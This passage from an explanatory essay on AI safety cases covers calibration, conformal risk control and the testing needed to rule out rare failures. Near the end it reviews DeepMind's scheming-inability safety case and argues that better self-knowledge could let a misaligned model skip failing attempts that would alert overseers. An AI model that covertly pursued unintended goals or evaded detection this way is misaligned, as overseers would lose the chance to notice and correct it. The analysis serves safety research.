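In driving and medicine, developers can reduce the problem by specifying the conditions under which a system may operate. Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car trained in San Francisco, where it would be unlikely to encounter snow. If its engineers plan to use it in Boston, they can foresee the change and prepare for it. They could also limit the car to dry roads above freezing, and enforce most of that limit with a thermometer and a weather report instead of a learned detector.

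Medical systems can use similar rules. Rudner and Toner warn that a model trained on images from one hospital's equipment may fail on another's, even if it has learned to be uncertain about common kinds of image damage. If the image file records which machine produced it, simple software can reject images from machines that are not on an approved list. Similar rules can check a patient's age or a medicine's name. The learned detector then only has to find cases that pass every rule but still differ from the tested ones, such as a retina scan showing a disease the model never learned.

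Those are often near shifts, so the developer needs evidence from the domain itself. According to *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), most detectors were designed and tuned on natural photographs. The paper's comparison required a new search for settings on each benchmark, using unfamiliar validation images where the benchmark provided them. For a retina system, a developer could collect scans of the diseases that doctors most often confuse with the ones the system handles. The developer should use some of those diseases only for tuning and others only for the final test, because a detector tuned on a disease may just have learned to recognize that disease. The test should also include harmless variation that the detector shouldn't reject, such as scans from a second approved machine.

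The detector's usefulness depends on both its miss rate and its false alarms. Suppose a clinic processes 10,000 scans, and 100 of them show a disease outside the model's training. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar scans would wrongly flag 495. With EVA02-L's 17% miss rate on NINCO, it would catch 83 of the 100 unfamiliar scans, so about one flag in seven would be correct. With the 65% miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, it would catch only 35, and about one flag in 15 would be correct. In either case, the clinic would need staff to review more than 500 flagged scans.

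With such results, a developer could claim that the system refers a measured share of scans showing any of the tested diseases, provided the scans come from approved machines and similar patients. To extend the claim to other diseases, the developer would have to argue that they look at least as different from familiar scans as the tested ones do. The results would not support a claim that the system refers every disease it has never seen.

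## What more training cannot guarantee

Better features and calibration rewards improve measured performance, but some mathematical limits remain however much training a model gets. One restricts what a certain kind of model can write. The others restrict what anyone can establish about a model from test results, and they can apply even to an excellent model. Each limit depends on assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid by designing the system differently.

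### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that closely matches its training text must make false statements at a certain rate, even if all the text is true. Their result covers arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

Suppose 20% of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. A standard statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further reports from the same source would be new to the model. A model that imitates the source must therefore write new lunch reports about 20% of the time. Nearly all possible lunch reports are false, and the model has no information about which unseen ones are true, so almost all of its new reports will be wrong.

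More precisely, let $m$ be the share of training facts that appear once, $n$ the number of training documents and $r$ the ratio of true statements to false ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{rate of false statements}\ \ge\ m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3r}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

If $m=20\%$, $\delta=1\%$, and there are a million documents and a million false statements for every true one, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.62%. A model with no miscalibration then makes false statements at least 19.3% of the time. "Calibration" here refers to how often the model writes various statements compared with how often they occur in real text. It does not involve the model's stated confidence, so the bound does not limit the calibration rewards described earlier.

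The bound is much weaker when there are fewer ways to be wrong. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the third term is about 82% and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that covers this case, as well as questions and "I don't know" replies. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthday answers that appear only once, a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

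More data won't necessarily reduce these errors, because in many natural collections the share of items that appear only once stays steady as the collection grows. But Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of published articles, or that follow rules, such as sums. They also constructed a nearly calibrated model that makes false statements at a rate no higher than $m$, so nobody can prove a much stronger bound without adding assumptions.

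Kalai and colleagues describe a system that easily avoids this problem. It answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes a false statement, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because it doesn't write like its training text. A prescription assistant can do the same for arbitrary facts such as a patient's current medicines, reading them from the medical record and declining to answer if the record is missing.

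Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true but dropped the requirement that the model be calibrated. If only one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of what the model writes beyond its training data is false. To avoid this, the model has to stop producing new statements or get outside information about them, which Das and Srivastava suggest could come from feedback on its outputs.

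Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not limit a model's self-knowledge. A model could invent reports of what people ate for lunch and still recognize every one as invented. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with evidence that models can often detect their own false statements. The theorem is therefore no reason to assume in a safety case that abstention must fail.

### Turning a confidence score into an error guarantee

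A developer can guarantee an error rate without knowing how a model works by testing it on *held-out* cases, which have known outcomes and were not used in training. *Conformal prediction* is a family of methods that do this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose the developer runs a prediction model on 99 held-out patients, sorts its errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 8 points. The doctor then gives each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 8 points.

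This range is right for at least 95% of new patients. If a new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The argument requires only that the cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. It works for any model, though a poor one will have larger errors and therefore wider ranges.

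*Risk control* applies the same idea to other kinds of error, including selective risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses it to choose a confidence threshold. Before looking at the held-out results, the developer picks a maximum selective risk $\alpha$, an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the developer counts the held-out answers the system would release and how many of them are wrong. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, then gives the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with those counts. Because the developer tests $K$ thresholds, each bound may have at most a $\delta/K$ chance of failing. The system uses the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$.

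The invented example below has 1,000 held-out questions, five thresholds, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, so each bound has a 1% chance of failing.

| Answer if confidence is at least | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 4.1% | yes |
| 90% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 4.3% | yes |
| 80% | 600 | 17 | 2.8% | 4.8% | yes |
| 65% | 800 | 32 | 4.0% | 5.9% | no |
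| 0% | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 10.2% | no |

The developer should choose the 80% threshold, which gives 60% coverage. At the 65% threshold, the true error rate could plausibly be above 5%, even though the observed error looks acceptable. If no threshold passes, the developer learns that the target is out of reach.

Dong and Shinnou tested the approach on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy over ten sampled answers as the confidence score. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 8.8% of questions when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 62% of them and was wrong on 4.0% of those. For Qwen2.5-3B, which started with a 16.3% error rate, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in 34 of 100 random splits of the data, and the model answered only 24% of questions in the others. Better training can therefore let a model answer more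 questions, but the guarantee comes from the held-out cases.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, because their procedure used every confidence score in the held-out set as a candidate threshold without dividing $\delta$ by $K$. For Vicuna-13B on common-sense questions, this procedure found no threshold for the 5% target in 86 of 100 splits, and in the other 14, the model's error rate on new questions averaged 5.5%. Even under the stricter procedure the theorem requires, the average error in successful splits can exceed the target, because the guarantee limits how often a bad threshold appears across all attempts, including those that produce no threshold. A developer who kept drawing new held-out sets until one passed would lose the guarantee.

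Standard conformal methods have a related weakness. Their guarantees typically average over possible data sets as well as new cases (Bian and Barber, 2023, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*), but the developer has only one data set, which might be unlucky. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee is more useful for a safety case because it limits the chance of drawing such a set to $\delta$.

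Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones, though some known changes are manageable. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a guarantee for cases where only the mix of known groups changes, such as when a clinic starts seeing more elderly patients. That guarantee does not cover a new disease or a new way of describing symptoms.

### A good average can hide individual failures

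Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but never right for patients under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them. Earlier work by Vladimir Vovk, and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without further assumptions.

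Their result applies when patients' details vary so finely that no two patients are identical. If a method must give every patient a range with a 95% chance of being right, whatever the true relationship between patients' details and their outcomes, then the average width of its ranges must be infinite for almost every patient. This is because any patient could be an exception, however many others the developer has studied.

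Barber and colleagues asked whether a guarantee for groups would be easier. Suppose a hospital wants 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients. It could aim for 99.5% accuracy overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, that group's error rate would be at most 5%. But the ranges would have to be much wider than for 95% accuracy, and they proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size. To protect every group that makes up 1% of patients, the hospital would need 99.95% accuracy overall.

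*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a similar result for outcomes that are either right or wrong. An assistant that handles 90% of its cases correctly might have a 10% risk of error on every case, or it might be certain to fail on a tenth of the cases and certain to succeed on the rest. If no case occurs twice, both possibilities produce the same pattern of test results, so more testing can't tell them apart.

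A confidence interval for the chance of success on a new case therefore has to allow for both. If every case has a 90% chance of success, a 95% interval that is valid without further assumptions must be at least 75 percentage points wide on average, however many cases the developer tests. If every case has a 99% chance of success, the minimum is 10 points.

The assistant's confidence in a particular case may be exactly right, and further training may make it right more often, but the developer can't prove from test results alone that it is right for a given patient. In a safety case, the developer can claim a measured error rate among all cases that receive 95% confidence, but not that each of those patients has a 95% chance of a correct decision.

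Another approach is to check each answer directly. In the theory of *interactive proofs*, a verifier questions a more powerful prover about a claim, and the chance of accepting a false claim shrinks rapidly with each round. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) built a version from ordinary language models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending its answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging them. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the verifier accepted 77% of answers without revision. Of those, 84% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest.

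The mathematical guarantee does not carry over to language models, because they may accept a bad argument or reject a good one. On the harder benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, or accepted the wrong answers more readily. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers lacking the necessary knowledge. A safety case could use such a verifier as a confidence estimator, with its selective risk measured as for any other estimator.

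### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a guarantee about the average is hard to obtain when failures must be very rare. Suppose a system has a failure rate $p$ and a developer tests it on $n$ independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures, which statisticians approximate with the *rule of three*. The number of trials needed rises quickly for lower failure rates, and a single failure increases it by more than half.

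| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 160 |
| 0.6% | 500 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even if doctors in the Utah pilot checked one renewal for each of the first 1,250 patients and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.24%. To support a claim that the error rate is at most one in 10,000, a clinic that handled 200 renewals a day would need 150 days, or 30,000 renewals, without an error. Only the cases the system answers count toward a claim about selective risk, so at 60% coverage the clinic would need 50,000 requests to get 30,000 answers.

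The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of the same ten patient histories provide much less evidence than a thousand different patients. Choosing among several thresholds further increases the number of trials needed. With the five thresholds in the earlier example, a developer who wanted a selective risk below 0.1% would need about 4,600 held-out answers with no errors.

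More training can reduce the true failure rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a given rate. If one model fails once in 1,000 cases and its successor once in a million, both will probably pass 500 trials without a failure, and both results support the same claim, that the failure rate is at most 0.6%. To claim more for the successor, the developer needs more trials or a different kind of evidence. The developer may also have to repeat earlier trials after retraining, unless it can argue that the relevant behavior has not become worse.

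### Why a narrow domain can escape

The impossibility results for individual cases apply when a method must work for every possible pattern in the data. The results on the learnability of out-of-distribution detection have a similar scope. A developer who knows something about the domain can rule out many of those patterns. For instance, if similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, one patient's outcome helps predict the outcomes of others like them. Barber and colleagues note that under such smoothness assumptions, the guarantee for individuals can be achieved as the amount of data grows. The developer then has to defend the assumption in the safety case on both medical and statistical grounds.

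A developer can also name the important groups in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes a method that achieves the promised accuracy in every group on a finite list, even if the groups overlap. However, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal in practice, which could make them less useful.

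Naming groups also increases the testing required. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6% in all of 20 groups, a developer would need about 1,000 trials without a failure in each, or 20,000 in total. This is feasible for common types of patient but may be impossible for rare ones. The developer could exclude the rare types from the system's scope and refer those patients to a doctor.

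Restricting the inputs so that exact repeats are possible helps even more. Lee and Barber (2021) studied this case in *Distribution-free inference for regression*. If the system gets one of two identical cases right and the other wrong, the developer learns that such cases carry a real risk, rather than each being a certain success or a certain failure. Repeats can therefore distinguish these two possibilities, which looked the same before.

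With $M$ equally likely inputs and $n$ test cases, the narrowest achievable confidence interval scales as

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}$$

as long as $M$ is well below $n^2$. Suppose that an assistant sees only a form with 1,000 possible combinations of medicine, age band and symptoms. With 10,000 test cases, this quantity is about 0.06. If the form allowed 100 million combinations, it would be 1, and the interval would not be informative. Free text allows so many different inputs that almost none would repeat. The exact width depends on further constants, and the interval is still valid only on average over inputs, but it can now shrink as the developer collects more data.

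A disadvantage of a simple form is that it can't distinguish between patients who differ only in ways it doesn't record. The developer would learn the error rate for a combination of boxes, but a patient with an unrecorded kidney problem could face a much higher risk than others who ticked the same boxes.

Some domains are small enough to test completely. A component that checks pairs from a list of 200 medicines for dangerous interactions has only 19,900 possible inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same pair, the developer can check every pair against a trusted reference, and the rule of three no longer applies because there are no untested cases. An assistant that includes this component may also have to interpret patients' descriptions of side effects. Nobody can list all the possible descriptions, so claims about that part of the system still depend on sampling.

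## How to write the claim in a safety case

Tests can show how often a system failed on a sample of cases, but a safety case has to make a claim about the system people will use. Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Its developer might claim that, within a specified domain, the assistant answers at least 70% of questions and at most 2% of its answers are seriously wrong. This claim depends on the assistant's self-knowledge, because the assistant declines any question on which its confidence is too low. In the safety case, the developer can choose not to rely on that self-knowledge, rely on future improvements to it, or rely only on what tests have shown.

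### Taking one claim apart

Nobody can test the claim until the developer defines its terms. Domain D could be English-language questions from the clinic's adult patients about the 200 medicines the clinic prescribes most. "The assistant" has to mean the model together with its instructions, its access to patient records and its confidence threshold, since changing any of these can change what it answers. An answer could count as seriously wrong if at least two of three physicians judge that following it might put a patient in hospital.

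Suppose the developer fixes the threshold in advance and draws a random 2,000 of the questions patients recently sent to the clinic's staff. The assistant answers 1,500 of them, and the physicians judge 18 of those answers seriously wrong. The observed rates are 75% for coverage and 1.2% for serious error. If the developer allows each bound a 2.5% chance of failing, it can say with 95% confidence that coverage is at least about 73% and that the rate of serious error is at most about 1.9%.

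The claim therefore passes, provided that several sub-claims hold. The table gives one possible defeater for each.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers at least 70% of questions | It answered 1,500 of 2,000 | Live records show that it answers only 62% (rebutting) |
| At most 2% of its answers are seriously wrong | Physicians found 18 serious errors in 1,500 answers | The physicians overlooked some errors (undermining) |
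| Questions in use resemble the test questions | The developer sampled recent questions at random | Patients ask an assistant things they would not ask a nurse (undercutting) |
| The assistant in use is the one tested | The developer recorded the version of every part | The company that supplies the model has updated it (undercutting) |

The claim would fail if the physicians overlooked just two serious errors, because the upper bound would rise to about 2.05%. The claim also doesn't cover the 500 questions that the assistant declined, which need their own sub-claim.

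A test result and a claim about future use are different statements, and the step from one to the other needs its own justification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call these a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful". They illustrate the gap with American bombers in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to be a reason to armor the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realized that the sample contained only planes that had survived, so hits to the engines were the most likely to bring a plane down. A clinic that estimated its error rate from patients' complaints would make a similar mistake, because patients who followed a wrong answer without noticing would not complain.

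### Confidence and remaining doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a stricter way of building safety cases. It requires that the sub-claims at each step guarantee the claim above them, and that the author actively search for doubts about the argument, called defeaters. The author is finished when no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

The method also asks whether the evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this, which the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the war, is

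$$\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \text{not }C)}$$

where $E$ is the evidence and $C$ is the claim. Suppose a developer tests only 50 answers and finds no serious errors. This would happen about 61% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 22% of the time if it were 3%. The ratio is only 2.8, so the result is weak evidence. Finding at most 18 serious errors in 1,500 answers would happen about 82% of the time at a 1% error rate and less than once in 10,000 tests at 3%.

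The 2% in the claim is separate from confidence that the claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a numerical target inside the claim, where evidence can support it directly, and then having an assessor judge the argument as a whole. In the newest version of their method, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they multiply confidence in the step from the measurement to the useful claim by confidence in the conditions it requires. Suppose an assessor thinks the claim is 95% likely to be true if the test questions are representative, and is 80% confident that they are. Overall confidence is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%.

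The developer can use this calculation to decide where to focus its effort. A larger test might raise the 95% to 99%, but overall confidence would rise only to 79%. If better evidence that the questions are representative raised the 80% to 90%, overall confidence would rise to about 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute numbers and use them mainly for comparisons like this.

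Bloomfield and Rushby's new method also changes how to read the 99.3% confidence that Barrett and colleagues found necessary in each component of their small cyber safety case. That figure came from two older methods, one that multiplies confidence across all the components and one that adds up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use, because both lower confidence with every added sub-claim, even one that independently supports the same conclusion. The figure is still reasonable when every component must hold and each could fail separately, but it is not a general standard for safety cases.

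The author needs to assess the risk of any doubts that can't be removed. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt significant if its risk is too large to accept, and the author must then fix the problem. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but could add up to too much risk, so the author has to keep count of them. They are manageable if their combined risk stays below the limit. Negligible doubts stay below it even when there are many. In the clinic's case, the possibility that physicians overlooked two errors is significant, because two missed errors would be enough to defeat the claim. The developer could address this doubt by having more physicians mark the answers or by testing more questions.

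Assurance 2.0 is limited here because it was developed mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls, that developers are expected to understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large language model that well. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyzes the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI systems and concludes that a combination of extensions to existing methods may go some way toward closing the gap with conventional systems.

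### Giving self-knowledge no credit

A cautious author could treat self-knowledge as a fixed weakness and claim that *other safeguards keep serious errors to 2% of the answers that reach patients, however poorly the assistant judges itself*. The argument is that the assistant may be confident and wrong on any question, and nobody can list in advance all the questions where this will happen. If the author also accepts that a safety case should count only reliable protection, the assistant's decisions to decline don't count, and the case must depend entirely on other safeguards.

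Suppose the developer recorded the answers that the assistant withheld, and the physicians judged 102 of those 500 seriously wrong. Together with the 18 released errors, that makes 120 in 2,000, or 6%. An author who gives no credit for declining must assume that 6% of released answers are seriously wrong, so the other safeguards have to catch two-thirds of them to reach 2%. A still more cautious author would allow for the assistant's confidence being so misleading that it withholds only correct answers. All 120 errors could then be among the 1,500 released answers, a rate of 8%, and the safeguards would have to catch three-quarters of them.

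Such safeguards fit naturally into a safety case for the whole system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that puts claims about a model alongside claims about redundancy, monitoring and human oversight in the surrounding system. A safety case author who gives self-knowledge no credit could use this structure to show what replaces it, though the paper doesn't argue for giving it none.

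This approach could rule out a useful system. If a pharmacist has to read every answer before a patient sees it, the clinic saves little time. The approach also ignores good evidence that the assistant detected many of its errors. In the test, 20% of the withheld answers were seriously wrong, compared with only 1.2% of the released ones. It would also be inconsistent to accept a test like this as evidence for a separate error-predicting classifier but not for the assistant's own confidence.

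A defender could reply that some harms are too serious and too rare for the test to rule out. Even if none of the 1,500 answers had contained fatal advice, the rule of three would leave open a rate of about one in 500. The assistant's self-knowledge may also fail for the same reason as its answer. An unfamiliar medicine could lead it to give the wrong dose confidently, whereas a fixed rule blocking any dose above the legal maximum would still work. This reply justifies giving self-knowledge no credit against fatal errors, but is much less persuasive for the 2% claim, which a test of practical size can check.

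### Taking credit for planned training

A more optimistic author could claim that *the assistant will keep serious errors to 2% once planned training has improved its self-knowledge*. Suppose that the current version is seriously wrong in 3% of its answers. The argument then needs four premises:

1. The developer will train the next version to judge its confidence better.
2. Such training has improved self-knowledge in comparable models.
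3. The improvement will carry over to questions in domain D.
4. It will be large enough, and come soon enough, to bring the error rate down to 2%.

The developer controls only the first premise. The second has good experimental support, though mostly from small models. The third is doubtful, because training that greatly improved discrimination on math often improved it only slightly on unfamiliar questions. Nobody can test the fourth until the new version exists. If the clinic's patients receive 10,000 answers a month in the meantime, they will get about 100 more serious errors each month than the claim allows.

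Even a test of an earlier version may reveal little about the current one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a system passed a test. Its developers had checked it thoroughly against the previous version, but the requirements had since changed a little. Without more information about what had changed, the earlier check was equally likely whether or not the oracle worked for the new version, so it was no evidence that the oracle did. A forecast of a model's self-knowledge is weaker still, because retraining can change the self-knowledge itself.

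Safety cases also rely on promises of future action, such as inspecting equipment every year, because the people responsible can commit to doing the inspections. A developer can likewise commit to training the assistant, but it can't promise that the training will work. It can therefore include the commitment in the safety case without assuming that the training will succeed.

There is still a good reason to think about training early. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development and not just because they passed their tests. On this view, a safety case should include how the developer trained the current version. But this supports giving credit only for training that has already happened, not for planned training.

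Aviation also shows how development evidence can make testing more powerful. A commercial aircraft's critical systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Proving this by testing alone would take one system about 115,000 years. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if the only evidence is $n$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is only about even. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults, the same test makes another $10n$ hours without a failure likely. The clinic's developer can't use this reasoning for the 2% claim, because the assistant made 18 serious errors in the test and so isn't free of faults.

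During development, Assurance 2.0 lets an author mark a step as incomplete by adding an explicit "something missing here" condition with no evidence behind it. A draft safety case could include planned training this way. Before release, the author would have to replace the placeholder with a test of the trained version, or lower the claim to what the current version can support.

### Treating self-knowledge as a measured property of one version

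The remaining option is to write the limits of the evidence into the claim. The developer could claim that version 3.1 of the assistant, with the instructions and threshold used in testing, answers at least 70% of questions in domain D and is seriously wrong in at most 2% of its answers. The developer would include in the claim that it lapses if the version or the domain changes.

This argument requires that the test was large enough, the physicians marked it properly, questions in use resemble those in the test, and nothing relevant has changed since. It needs no premise about future models or about why the assistant's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An author can accept it whether they think self-knowledge has permanent limits or expect it to improve quickly. If a later version is better, the developer can test it and make a stronger claim.

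A lapsed claim may still be true. In Assurance 2.0, a successful defeater normally makes the claim above it *unsupported*, because a reason to doubt a claim does not prove the opposite. If the supplier updates the model, the assistant may be as safe as before, or safer, but the developer no longer has evidence of this and has to go back to the earlier version, add other safeguards or test again.

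If each of the three physicians spends two minutes on each of the 1,500 answers, each retest takes 150 hours. With monthly updates, that is 1,800 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. A developer could reduce this work by reusing the questions, provided that it has not trained or adjusted the assistant on them. If 80% of the new version's answers match ones the physicians have already marked, only 300 remain, which takes 30 hours. That is little work for a popular assistant, but it may be a reason for a small clinic to accept fewer updates.

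The objection that tests may not resemble use is harder to answer. Patients might ask the assistant about matters they never raised with staff, or give less detail because they expect it to have read their records. Writing "domain D" into the claim does not prevent this, but the other options face the same difficulty. An author who doesn't rely on self-knowledge has to test the safeguards that replace it, and those tests may not resemble use either. An author who relies on planned training has to assume that tests will resemble use for a system that doesn't exist yet.

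For a claim like the 2% limit, the measured version therefore seems best, because it counts demonstrated self-knowledge without depending on a forecast. The same safety case can still assume that self-knowledge prevents no fatal errors, and can list planned training among the developer's commitments. The right wording depends on how serious and how rare the failure is, so a single safety case may need more than one wording.

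### Keeping the claim up to date

A claim that lapses when something changes is useful only if someone notices the change. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Zhao proposes software that detects such changes automatically. Each safety claim becomes a record containing the property's name, a description in words, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the claim holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before each release, the software compares the records with a written policy and blocks any version that doesn't comply. Zhao demonstrated this with a prototype for a system that looks up documents before answering.

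For the clinic, the metric would be the upper bound on serious errors, and its value would be 1.9%. The context would include the instructions, the threshold and the types of patient. If someone edited the instructions, the record would no longer match them and the software would block the release.

The approach also covers properties whose type changes during training. In Zhao's example, a dataset either contains personal information or does not. A model trained on it may have memorized some of the data, so the yes-or-no property is replaced by a measure of how well the model resists attacks that try to reveal the memorized data.

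A hash of the model file can't detect changes in the patients, and a clinic that rents a model through another company's service can't compute the hash because it doesn't have the file. The clinic could instead send the service a fixed set of questions every day and look for changes in the answers, though it might miss a small change. Rules for combining components also need justification. When two models vote on an answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. That rule would not work for an assistant that summarizes a patient's record and then answers from the summary, because if each step goes seriously wrong 2% of the time, up to 4% of the answers could be affected.

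Records from actual use can fill some of these gaps. Lee and colleagues propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements and keeping approved versions in a registry so that regulators can trace what changed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how aircraft makers build confidence in stages. On the first day, they need evidence only for the first few months and the first few aircraft, not for the fleet's whole lifetime. Experience from that period then supports the next.

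This works more slowly for an assistant that changes often. Suppose physicians check 100 released answers a week. If the rate of serious errors doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%, they will find an average of 2.4 a week instead of 1.2, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance in a single week. After 13 weeks, the expected total is 31 instead of 16, and the difference is fairly clear. But if the supplier updates the model every month, no version stays in use for 13 weeks. The developer can check more answers, accept fewer updates or rely more on tests before release.

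### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) shows how these problems arise in practice. Google DeepMind had argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers examined the safety case using Assurance 2.0, each spending about a day a week on it for three months.

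The safety case has two premises. The first is that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

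The reviewers praised the clear argument and DeepMind's decision to release the tests, but found that the safety case left important terms undefined. It did not specify how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the AI model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's approximately 185,000 employees. The clinic's claim would have the same problem if it left "the assistant" or "seriously wrong" undefined.

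They also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. Both incidents required access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, but no stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

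The test results supported a narrower conclusion than the safety case needed. The reviewers judged them to be moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two judgments about situational awareness. They found the exercise helpful for their own thinking but did not find its outputs directly useful, so the method may be more useful for the questions it raises than for any score it produces.

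DeepMind had named several defeaters but said that its argument would still hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also argued that behavioral tests alone cannot justify a decision when failure could be catastrophic. That criticism also applies to measured claims about self-knowledge, which is another reason to limit those claims to failures common enough to measure.

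The review may be stricter than the safety case deserves. The reviewers judged the safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or published it as exploratory research. They attribute the gaps to the current state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

### When better self-knowledge raises the risk

The reviewers also asked how long the safety case would remain valid. The argument depends on the model lacking situational awareness, but developers are working to build this ability because it makes models more useful. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend specifying in such a safety case what observed behavior would make it invalid.

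Self-knowledge raises a similar problem, although the reviewers did not study it directly. A model that can predict which tasks it would fail wastes fewer attempts on them. This helps when the goal is legitimate, but it equally helps someone misusing the model, or a *misaligned* model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In these cases, failures can protect others because they take time and may attract attention. Suppose a system succeeds in one attempt in ten and can't predict which one. It will fail about nine times for every success, and each failure gives an overseer a chance to notice. With perfect foresight, the system would make only the successful attempt.

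This argument rests on an analogy with situational awareness, and nobody has established how large the effect is. Barkan and colleagues showed that some models earn more when they learn to decline tasks they might fail, but their experiment involved harmless programming contracts. Better self-knowledge also makes a model's existing abilities more dependable rather than adding new ones, so it matters most for tasks the model can already do some of the time.

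The same test result can support one claim in a safety case and weaken another. A developer that improves a model's self-knowledge may be able to make a stronger claim about accidental errors, but it should recheck any claim that the model is too unreliable to do serious harm deliberately. When assessing accidents, it is cautious to assume that the model can't tell when it is about to fail, but when assessing misuse and misalignment, it is cautious to assume that it can.

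## When to release a model or loosen its supervision

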